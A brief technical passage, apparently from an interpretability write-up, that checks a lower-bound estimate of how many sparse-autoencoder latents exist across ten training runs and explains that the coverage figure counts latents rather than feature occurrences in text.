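A reader can check the main figures. The lower bound is 90,000 + 0.9 × 50,000²/(2 × 12,500) = 180,000. The ten runs contain 250,000 latents in total, and 50,000 of them appear only once, so about 20% of the latents in another run should be new.

Coverage here means the share of latents in a further training run, not the share of feature occurrences in text. The share of occurrences could be considerably higher, because latents that fire often are more likely to recur. If the researchers also had a good estimate of how many features are active per token, they could add the upper bound k/p.
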